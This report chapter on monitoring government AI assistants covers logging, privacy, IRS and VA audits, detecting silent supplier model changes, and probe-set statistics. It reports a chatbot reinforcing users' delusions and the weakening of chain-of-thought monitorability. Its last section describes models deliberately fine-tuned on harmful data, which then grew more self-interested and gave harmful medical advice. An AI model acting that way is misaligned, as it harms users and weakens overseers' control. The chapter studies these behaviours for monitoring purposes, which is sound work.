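Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and an agency may be able to log them. They can provide useful leads but are an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

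In the SNAP example, the reasoning might mention the old manual page, but this would not show that the page caused the error, because the model could have learned the old age limit in training. A stronger test is to repeat the request several times with the old page and several times with a corrected one. If only the corrected page produces the right answer, the page affects the answer. The agency needs the other fields in the log to reproduce the original conditions for this test.

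### Privacy

A complete log contains a lot of information about people who had little choice about using the service. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an early version of the format, requires that operators be able to turn off the recording of questions and answers, partly because users may enter personal information. With recording off, an agency can still see that the model or a setting changed, but it can't check whether an answer was correct.

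Restricting access can also make faults harder to investigate. Willison's *Anthropic*, a blog post about an earlier set of faults in the company's models, quotes the company on why they were difficult to investigate. Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported as feedback, so the engineers could not examine the ones they needed to find the bugs. An agency could allow named investigators to open such records for a stated reason, and log each access.

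Redaction works better if it keeps the facts that determine the answer. The answer to the SNAP question can be checked without the claimant's name, but not without her age. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with the full text in a separate store under stricter access. A hash alone offers little protection for an identity number. US Social Security numbers have nine digits, so someone could hash all one billion possible numbers and look for a match. A random case number with a separately guarded key is safer.

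Aggregate analysis reduces the need for people to read individual conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which Anthropic gave three outside research groups summaries drawn from about 250,000 conversations per group. Anthropic still had to review the summaries for privacy and safety risks, and it redacted some before sharing them. An agency could use similar summaries to notice that more people are asking about a new benefit, but not to check an individual answer against the rules or link it to an appeal.

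How long to keep the log depends on what the agency wants to compare and on any legal duty. If it deletes everything after a year, it can no longer re-examine its baseline. It could delete most full-text records once the time for appeals has passed, but keep a redacted random sample from the first months for as long as the assistant is in service. The version numbers and dates in the audit trail contain little personal information, so the agency can keep them much longer.

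The hardest choice is whether to log protected characteristics such as sex, ethnicity or disability, which are sensitive but necessary for detecting drift that affects some groups more than others. Suppose a group makes up 5% of claimants, and its error rate rises from 10% to 30% while everyone else's stays at 10%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 11%, and an agency that hasn't logged who belongs to the group would probably ignore the increase.

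An agency can record these fields without giving them to the assistant. Amsterdam kept gender and nationality out of Smart Check's inputs but used them to measure whom the model wrongly flagged. An agency can likewise store the fields in a separate table and join them to the log only for analysis. It can also use them to select extra records from a small group for review, since a random sample of 200 requests would include only about 10 from the group in this example.

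### The US tax service's chat records

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had years of chat logs but could not use them to show whether its service worked. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the IRS's inspectorate, TIGTA, covers the chat tools of the department that handles unpaid taxes and missing returns. Taxpayers start with a scripted chatbot and can then ask for a live chat with an employee. Neither is a language-model assistant, but the same record-keeping faults could occur with one.

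The inspectors found more than 16,000 live chat records suggesting that an employee was handling several chats at once. The system allowed no more than three, but 193 of these records showed between 4 and 603. IRS technical staff suspected that employees were leaving finished chats open, which inflated the recorded time per chat. The system closed such chats automatically only after four hours.

An automatic check could have caught the 193 impossible values, but plausible errors are harder to find. The inspectors picked 40 employees whose records showed believable averages, between 1.20 and 3.88 chats at once, and read the transcripts, which confirmed that 24 of them had handled several chats at once. The inspectors did not choose the 40 at random, so the proportion may not hold for other employees, but even believable numbers in these reports needed checking against the original conversations.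 The IRS limited employees to one chat at a time in April 2025, yet reports from that autumn still showed up to 11 chats at once. By December, the IRS and its supplier had not found the cause.

Employees were supposed to give each finished chat an outcome code of resolved, disconnected or referred to the telephone line. For 2023 and 2024, the reports contained 635,684 codes but only 613,056 live chats. TIGTA found that employees sometimes closed a chat without a code and sometimes chose more than one. Because these mistakes partly cancel out in the totals, the number of faulty records could be much larger than the difference of 22,628.

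The 635,684 also includes 136,838 abandoned chats, in which the taxpayer left before reaching an employee. No employee could have coded these, which leaves 498,846 codes from employees. If the 613,056 chats include the abandoned ones, there are more of these codes than chats that reached an employee. If they don't, at least 114,210 chats have no code.

The main result also depends on how an agency counts abandoned chats. TIGTA counts them as unresolved and finds that employees resolved 46% of chats. The IRS leaves them out of its performance analysis, which would raise the figure to 58%. An agency that switched definitions from one year to the next would see a 12-point change even if the service had stayed the same. The "resolved" code also covers people whom employees referred elsewhere in the IRS, so it does not show that the taxpayer got a correct answer.

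The IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025, although it had no performance measures for its chat tools. It had also credited the chatbot with reducing telephone demand, but had no analysis to support this. Live chat began in 2017, but the supplier had set the system to provide only 18 months of report data, so the inspectors could get none from before February 2023. The IRS had also stopped surveying live-chat users in September 2022.

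TIGTA tested the scripted chatbot separately in March 2025. It followed 206 paths through the menus and found that 29 of the responses needed improvement, some because of broken links. The chatbot failed to recognise or responded poorly to 44 of 53 search terms, and sometimes displayed programming code. Since the IRS had not assessed the chatbot's accuracy before, these results can't show how many faults were there from the start and how many developed later. The chatbot also asked users whether its information had been helpful, but IRS officials told TIGTA that they did not collect or review the users' answers.

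The Spanish version had no search box, so its users could choose only from the menus. Logging each session's language would let the IRS compare how often English and Spanish speakers get an answer. The IRS agreed with all nine of the inspectors' recommendations. It said it had corrected the broken links and asked its supplier to add Spanish search.

### Chat tools in the US veterans' health service

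The US veterans' health service had less to examine because it could not tell which clinical records its staff had written with AI. It offers staff two general chat tools for work that may involve patient information, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and staff could copy the output into patients' records. In January 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspectorate warned that the service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools (VA OIG, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

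The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June and found no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. The inspectors turned to indirect evidence, including an internal discussion site about VA GPT with 10,997 active users over 90 days. They also found 135 prompts staff had shared with one another, of which 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes. This evidence shows that staff used the tools for clinical work, but not how many patients were affected.

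The service's safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI, and a safety manager might file an incident under the patient's injury without knowing that an AI tool had contributed. VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The rate in the veterans' service may differ, and it can't be estimated from the safety reports.

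The service applied stricter rules to another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", a category that requires testing before use and continued monitoring. It did not class the chat tools this way, although staff used them for similar notes. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, stressed the responsibility of individual users, and pointed to federal instructions to avoid unnecessary bureaucracy. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text instead of finding existing pages.

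After the January warning, the service began working to add an AI category to its safety reports. It accepted the three June recommendations, the first only in principle, and aimed to complete them by April 2027. VA OIG listed all three as open in mid-June. The new category would help when someone already suspects that AI played a part in an incident, but to find the other affected records, the service would need a label on each note that an AI tool helped to write.

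Neither tool could search the web during the inspection, but the service has since reported that Copilot Chat can. This gives clinicians access to newer information, but it also changes the sources behind the answers. Without labels on the notes, the service cannot directly compare those staff wrote with Copilot before and after the change.

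## Detecting that the supplier has changed the model

An agency's log can show which model the software requested and which one answered, but only by name. The supplier may change the model without changing its name, and how freely it does so depends on how the agency gets access to the model.

### Snapshots, moving names and finished products

A snapshot is the most stable option, and GOV.UK Chat has used one. It can be hard to tell from a model's name whether it is a snapshot. Anthropic states that claude-sonnet-4-6 refers to a single snapshot, and that it does not update that snapshot's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or configuration. The older name claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, so the model behind it can change.

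A supplier can switch some model names to a different model without any change to the agency's software. For example, OpenAI's chat-latest points to the model used in ChatGPT, and the company's *Changelog* (2026) lists releases or updates of it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. OpenAI recommends its other models for services in production.

Suppliers also retire snapshots. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months after the date in its name. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to US public bodies through Azure Government, lets customers on its standard plan move to each new default version automatically, move only when their current version retires, or refuse automatic upgrades. An agency that refuses them must switch by hand before the retirement date, or its assistant stops working. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default,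 which is short if staff have to review a thousand answers again. Agencies have more time for testing if they wait until their version retires or refuse automatic upgrades.

With a finished product, such as the Copilot Chat that clinicians use in the US veterans' health service, the supplier also controls the instructions and tools. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, shows how much can change in a month. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 presidential actions and 15 imagined reforms through their consumer interfaces. Three of the services changed under the same name:

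- Mistral's chatbot moved to a new system on 27 September. Its average confidence in its scores for the presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and its comments on them became almost three times as long. The main visible sign was a renamed option.
- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later cutoff date for its knowledge than usual. Its comments were about 16% longer on those days.
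- On five days in the week before its successor came out, Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral scores. At one setting, the share of zeros rose from 0.3% to 8%. Vasilyev found no documented cause.

Vasilyev looked at the data before choosing the five Opus days, which exaggerates the contrast, but there was also a difference between all days before the successor's release and all days after it. Business customers may get more notice of model changes than users of a consumer chatbot.

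### What can change behind a name

The most obvious way a supplier can change a model is to give it new weights. The supplier can also store the same weights with fewer digits (quantisation), which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly alters its calculations. It can edit hidden instructions that the model receives before the agency's own, adjust the filters that block certain questions and answers, or replace the hardware and software that run the model.

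OpenAI's changelog records changes to how its models run or behave under the same model name. On 3 February 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimising the serving software, without changing the weights. On 13 March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images, and noted that some uses might improve. An assistant that reads scanned letters could have become more accurate that day without any action by the agency. Reading the changelog is an easy first check, but the agency needs its own test to detect changes that a supplier doesn't announce.

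### Log-probability tracking

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some services will return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect changes as follows:

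1. Send the model a fixed prompt, the single letter "x", and request one token in reply.
2. Record the log probabilities that come back, usually for the top 5 to 20 tokens.
3. Repeat this several times in each of two periods. The values fluctuate even when the model is the same, because other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the calculation.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
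5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all n tokens.

The result is the test statistic

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(1) − āᵢ(2)|,

where āᵢ(1) and āᵢ(2) are token i's average log probabilities in the two periods. An invented example with three tokens shows why this is so sensitive.

| Token | Probability, first period | Probability, second period | Difference in log probability |
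|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 0.12 |
| B | 5% | 15% | 1.10 |
| C | 2% | 2% | 0 |

Here S is 1.22 / 3, or about 0.41. Token A is by far the most likely reply in both periods, so someone who saw only the text would need many repetitions to notice a change. Nearly all of S comes from token B, which the model rarely writes.

To check whether 0.41 is more than noise, an agency can pool the replies from both periods, shuffle them into two random groups many times, and calculate S for each shuffle. If fewer than, say, 1% of the shuffles give a value of at least 0.41, the test counts as positive. Running this test every hour would produce about 88 false positives a year even if the model never changed, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule.

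Chauvin and colleagues first tried the method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models. They measured accuracy as the probability that a changed model gets a higher S than an unchanged one compared with itself, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a test with 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and a method that compares longer pieces of text scored 0.670. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra test overlap, so it is uncertain which is more accurate overall, but log-probability tracking is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking with one request an hour costs $0.14 a year, while the algebra test would cost $332 and the text comparison $146.

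### The field study

The same researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers. An endpoint is an address at which one company serves one model. They queried the endpoints hourly for a total of more than four months, though some for only part of that time, and collected more than 1.7 million responses.

Every hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The change in the table would not have triggered this alarm. The laboratory test could detect a single step of further training, but the field study was much less sensitive and probably missed many small changes.

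It still found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints of 7 providers. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies offer as a service. This is partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models, but the rate of change also differed between providers. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which appear to account for the three changes in closed models, had about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the other seven providers. OpenAI had none in the equivalent of 6.9 years of monitoring one endpoint. The comparison is rough because only three changes affected closed models, but an agency that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company has good reason to monitor it.

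Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real changes, or how many others the rule missed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The threshold of 12 standard deviations makes ordinary noise an unlikely explanation, but some of the changes may have been trivial. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text.

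The method also depends on the supplier's cooperation. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. A supplier could also recognise the test prompt and keep its replies constant, although it would risk its reputation if customers found out.

### Services that return only text

For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which the model gives two possible first tokens almost exactly equal probability. At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most likely token, but if two are tied, tiny fluctuations in the calculation decide between them, and the reply varies from one request to the next. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token comes back every time. A change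 that small would not alter the reply to an ordinary prompt, where one token is clearly the most likely.

Setting up the test involves sending many very short prompts to the model three times each and keeping those whose replies vary. The researchers chose five of these and sampled each 50 times as a reference. Each later check sends the five prompts three times each, 15 requests in all, and measures how far the mix of replies has moved from the reference.

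Using several prompts helps avoid false alarms. If two replies are equally likely, three requests will all return the same one a quarter of the time, even if the model is unchanged. The chance of this happening on all five prompts in the same check is about 0.1%.

In laboratory tests on nine small models, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9 on the same scale as before. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at a similar cost, and 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

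The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could confirm one of these from Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with about twice as many parameters. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the test can detect a real replacement behind an unchanged name. As in the earlier study, the number of missed changes is unknown.

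The method works less well for the models an agency is most likely to buy. In a separate search of 131 inexpensive endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on 78%, but the search excluded expensive models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's written reasoning, because the first token was not visible. The test also requires a temperature of 0, but *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that users can't set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5 series of reasoning models.

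### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that an update can alter a model's behaviour. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. The study shows how a service can change when the supplier points a model name to a newer snapshot or retires the snapshot the service uses. It doesn't show that OpenAI secretly changed a snapshot, because the versions compared were openly different.

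Between March and June, GPT-4 became better at solving a set of programming problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code. The share of its answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic checker could not run code with those marks. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March.

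The drop in mathematics is harder to interpret. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, pointed out that the study had asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime but had used only primes. The critique added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On this evidence, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed.

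Chen and colleagues' revised study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. The critique left out numbers with small factors, while the revised study drew from all composites in its range, at least half of which are even and easy to recognise. The March version may have been able to spot easy composites but not hard ones. Both sides found that the June version no longer followed instructions to reason step by step, but this change in behaviour does not prove that it had lost ability.

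A model update can disrupt an agency's service as badly by changing the format of the answers as by making the model less capable, but the remedy differs. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) describes a tool that reproduced 164 software bugs with the March version of GPT-3.5 but only 72 with the June version. The tool expected single test methods, but the newer model wrote whole test files. After the researchers rewrote the prompt, performance was similar to before. A benefits assistant whose software extracts a payment date from the model's answer could break in the same way, leaving users without the date until someone fixed the prompt.

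Chen and colleagues also ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on a set of opinion questions. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of answers differed, far more than the noise between runs. On a US medical licensing exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, but its accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points because corrections offset many of the new errors.

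### ChatGPT-5 under one name

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent example, this time under a single model name. The researchers studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, using a second AI model to play the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. They tested gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of an earlier project, which had used the same 14 opening messages in mid-August.

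In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion was roughly ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In October, helpful behaviour was far more common. ChatGPT-4o, tested in the same way, behaved about the same on both dates, so a difference in the test procedure probably doesn't explain the change. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per date and an AI model graded them for this comparison. OpenAI also openly described the model name as pointing to the snapshot then in use in ChatGPT, so the model behind the name could change.

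Kirgis and colleagues also found that what was supposed to be the same model behaved very differently depending on how they accessed it. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the programming interface that software developers use. An agency whose staff work in a chat window should therefore run its tests there too, even though this is slower.

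*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that neither this study nor the 2023 one states the smallest change it could have detected. This matters little for changes as large as these, but if such a test had found no change, an agency could not have known how much drift the test might have missed.

### What an alarm leaves open

A change in the reply to "x" shows that the model or the way the supplier runs it has changed, but not whether claimants now get worse answers. To find that out, the agency has to ask the assistant realistic questions and compare the answers with earlier ones. The "x" test is useful mainly because it is cheap enough to run every hour and can show when the more expensive comparison is worth doing.

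These tests also miss changes in the agency's own documents and instructions, because they send a prompt straight to the model. In the SNAP example, hourly tests of the model would not have revealed the outdated page. Sending "x" through the whole assistant wouldn't solve the problem, since harmless edits to the document index could also set off alarms. The audit trail is a better source for changes the agency makes itself.

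## Repeating a fixed set of questions to measure a change in behaviour

An agency can check whether an assistant's answers have become worse by asking it a fixed set of realistic questions (a probe set), scoring the replies, and repeating this at regular intervals and after every alarm. Because the questions stay the same, a shift in who contacts the service can't affect the score. The questions go through the whole assistant, so the score also reflects edits to the instructions and the document index.

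### Two examples to build on

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well language models answer questions about SNAP. Each of its 459 scenarios has an opening question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and background facts that come out during the conversation, such as the size of the bonus. One model plays the client, and a second marks the answers against about seven criteria per question, which SNAP policy experts have validated. Vals AI bases its published scores on a random 230 of the questions, which it uses for nothing else.

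On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score at 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 74.90% and a model called Wonder Full at 73.75%. Newer versions don't always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64%, six points below Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63%, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency that accepted either upgrade without running its own test might have made its answers about benefits worse.

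These scores are the share of criteria met, so 77% does not mean that 77% of clients would get a fully correct answer. In one published example, a client asks how long leftover benefits stay on a card in Missouri. The model met three of the five criteria but could not establish which of two federal options Missouri uses, and that choice can affect when the client loses the money. An agency could mark some criteria as essential and count an answer as wrong if it misses any of them.

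The format of the test also has a large effect on scores. In a Vals AI study published in June, models averaged 28.2% when they had to answer immediately and 52.7% when they could ask the client questions first. If an agency began with a format that didn't let the assistant ask questions and later switched to one that did, the assistant's score could rise by more than 20 points without any change in the assistant. The agency should choose the format that matches the live service and keep it.

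The same applies to the judge. Vals AI's judge agreed with experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria. It failed 15 criteria that the experts had passed and passed 7 that they had failed, so it was somewhat too strict. A constant bias like this largely cancels out when an agency compares two runs, but only if the same judge scored both. If the supplier retires the judge model, the agency can have the replacement rescore the old replies, provided the agency has kept them.

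Some tasks have no single correct answer. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, report a Stanford project with Colorado's labour department on a tool for unemployment claims. When a claimant and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator has to send them follow-up questions, which the tool drafts. The researchers drew 200 past claims, chosen to include claimants of different races, genders and preferred languages. Eight adjudicators wrote questions for these claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. Six of the department's quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. Claimants' records stayed on systems the department controlled.

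In 54% of comparisons, the reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions that staff had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the original questions. This does not by itself show that the tool improved on ordinary practice, because the drafts that adjudicators wrote during the trial without the tool also beat the original questions, by 56% to 26%, and those they wrote with it were no better. The adjudicators in the trial may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew that someone would check their work.

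An agency that compares this year's scores with last year's faces a similar problem, because the reviewers or their standards may have changed. It can avoid this by saving the old answers and showing them to reviewers beside the new ones, in random order and without dates. Magesh and colleagues ran their trial only once, but an agency could give its tool the same 200 claims every quarter and compare the drafts this way.

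### Writing and dating the questions

This table shows what two invented entries in a probe set might contain.

| | Benefits | Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | "I'm 58 and lost my job. Can my SNAP run out?" | "Been throwing up since last night, feel awful" |
| Facts given only if asked | Lives alone, no health problems | Has diabetes and has skipped insulin |
| Reference answer | Yes, after three months, unless she works enough hours or qualifies for an exemption | Needs emergency assessment now |
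| Essential criteria | States the time limit and mentions exemptions | Asks about chronic illness and does not advise waiting at home |
| Rules that apply | SNAP rules under the 2025 law | Current edition of the hospital's triage scale |
| Valid until | Next change to the work rules | Next edition of the scale |

Two qualified people should write the reference answer separately and settle any disagreement before the first run. If they can't agree, the question is better suited to side-by-side comparison.

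When a rule changes, the agency should give the old reference answer an end date and add a new one, instead of overwriting it. It can then report separate scores for the questions whose answers stayed the same, which show whether the assistant has changed, and for the rest, which show whether it applies the new rule. Suppose a reform changes 12 of 275 reference answers and the assistant, which had all 12 right, keeps giving the old ones. The overall score falls by 4.4 percentage points, and without separate scores the agency might suspect that the supplier had changed the assistant.

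Questions should cover rare topics as well as common ones. Only six of the 230 questions behind the published *Public Benefits Bench* scores concern overpayments or fraud, and only three concern denials. Vals AI notes that the benchmark has too few questions on immigration and too many from California and New York. An agency could set a minimum number of questions for each topic where a wrong answer does serious harm, even if few people ask about it.

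Asking each question in several wordings shows whether the answer depends on the wording. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University had a language model write six versions of each question. In a triage set, one version might say "worst headache ever" and another "terrible headache". The agency also needs each question in its claimants' main languages, and a fluent caseworker or nurse should check the translations. It should compare the answers in each language with that language's own baseline, since an update could make the Spanish answers worse without changing the English ones.

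Finally, the agency should keep some of the questions secret as a reserve. If questions become public, a supplier may train a model on them, even by accident, and the score will rise without any benefit to claimants. The agency's own engineers can have the same effect by adjusting the assistant's instructions until it answers the known questions correctly. The engineers should therefore never see the reserve, and the agency should use it only a few times a year. If the score rises on the known questions but not on the reserve, the improvement probably won't extend to real claimants' questions. The supplier's servers still receive the reserve questions during a run, so the contract should forbid training on them.

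### How much an unchanged assistant varies

Even with the temperature set to 0, the same question can produce different replies. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* put each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times at this setting. The number of different replies divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, or about five to seven different replies per prompt, and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every reply was different. These figures measure only differences in wording, in two older models, and differently worded replies can both be correct.

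An agency therefore needs to know how often the marks change. In a null test, it runs the whole set twice while nothing about the assistant has changed, so any difference between the two scores is noise. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model version and settings, using 30 questions with six paraphrases each. Rises and falls nearly cancelled out, leaving an average difference of 0.6 percentage points, but a typical pair of runs differed by about 3 points. An agency that saw a 3-point fall on a set like this would have no reason to think anything had changed.

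The null test also checks the confidence intervals. A 95% interval should wrongly exclude zero in about 5% of comparisons, or 2 of 40. Kaplan's intervals did so in 2 of 40 comparisons for one set of questions, 1 of 40 for another and none for a third.

Most of the noise came from the models, not the judge. When the judge scored 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same mark. The judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. For sets like these, an agency would gain more precision from extra questions than from a more consistent judge. Kaplan also found that the same model's score could differ by up to about 3 points between rented servers. An agency that uses a supplier's servers can't control this variation, but it can include it in its noise estimate by running some null tests a few days apart.

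### How many questions are enough

Suppose an assistant gets 90% of questions right and the agency wants to notice a fall to 85%. The standard error of a difference is the typical gap between the measured and true differences due to chance. A common rule treats a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons. But this rule would detect a true change of exactly 1.96 standard errors only half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable change is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

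If the agency writes a new set of questions for each run, the number it needs per run is

n = 2.8² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

If it asks the same questions both times, it can compare each answer with the earlier answer to the same question. Questions that the assistant gets right both times, or wrong both times, then add nothing to the difference. Suppose 7% of answers turn from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, which again gives a fall of 5 points. The number of questions is now

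n = 2.8² × (0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 275.

The paired comparison needs fewer than half as many questions, and so costs less, because it removes the chance that one run draws an easier set than the other. At the $3.95 per test question that Vals AI lists for Claude Opus 5, a run of 275 questions costs about $1,100 and a run of 680 costs about $2,700. The table shows the minimum detectable change for sets of different sizes, assuming that 90% of answers are correct at the start and, in the paired case, that 9% of answers change.

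| Questions per run | New questions each time | Same questions each time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 275 | 8 points | 5 points |
| 680 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 2,000 | 3 points | 2 points |

Pairing helps less if the assistant's answers vary from one run to the next. If 11% of answers change from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right, accuracy still falls by 5 points, but the agency needs about 525 questions to detect the fall. A null test before the first real comparison shows how many answers change by chance. If many do, the agency can ask each question several times and score it by the share of correct replies.

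Paraphrases of a question do not count as separate questions, because their answers tend to be similar. In Kaplan's data, this similarity multiplied the variance of some comparisons by up to three. At a factor of three, 276 answers to 46 questions in six versions each would give only about as much information as answers to 90 separate questions. To calculate the confidence interval correctly, Kaplan drew random samples of whole questions, keeping all six versions of each together.

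A question set that can detect a 5-point change in the overall score can't detect a change that small in every topic. With 30 questions on overpayments, the minimum detectable change is about 15 points. Yet an overall score can hide a large change in one area. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that a deliberately altered model's score across seven kinds of behaviour had moved by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its score on one of the seven had fallen by about 18 points. The agency should look at topics separately but expect more false alarms. With ten topics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm per run.

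### When the test finds no change

A result within the noise may mean that nothing has changed or that the test was too small to detect a change. The agency can use an equivalence bound to estimate how large a change could still be present. To find the bound, it calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and takes the smallest range centred on zero that contains the whole interval.

Suppose 10 of 275 answers change from right to wrong and 8 change from wrong to right. The score falls by 0.7 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.8, so the equivalence bound is 3.3 points. If the agency decided before launch that it could tolerate a fall of up to 5 points, it can leave the assistant in service. If it could tolerate a fall of only 2 points, the result is inconclusive and the agency needs to test more questions.

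Before it sees the results, the agency should decide how large a change it will tolerate. The limit should differ between services, because a 3-point rise in missed emergencies in triage could kill people, while the same rise in wrong answers about office opening hours would be a nuisance.

### Kaplan's test with deliberate changes

A null test shows that a measurement stays near zero when nothing has changed. Kaplan deliberately altered two small open-weight models to find out whether the measurement also detects a real change. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers directly. Kaplan trained copies of each on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. For Qwen, that share rose from 0% to 100% in eleven steps.

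Kaplan then tested the models on three other kinds of behaviour. Thirty questions tested for self-interest, or whether a model declines resources or access that its task doesn't require. Another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a further 35 asked for help with something clearly harmful. Each altered copy also answered up to 240 new medical questions. Kaplan always compared the results with those of a copy trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful data from the effect of training in general.

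The table shows the results for Qwen with reasoning on and off. The self-interest columns give the percentage-point change in how often the model chose the acceptable answer.

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
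| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

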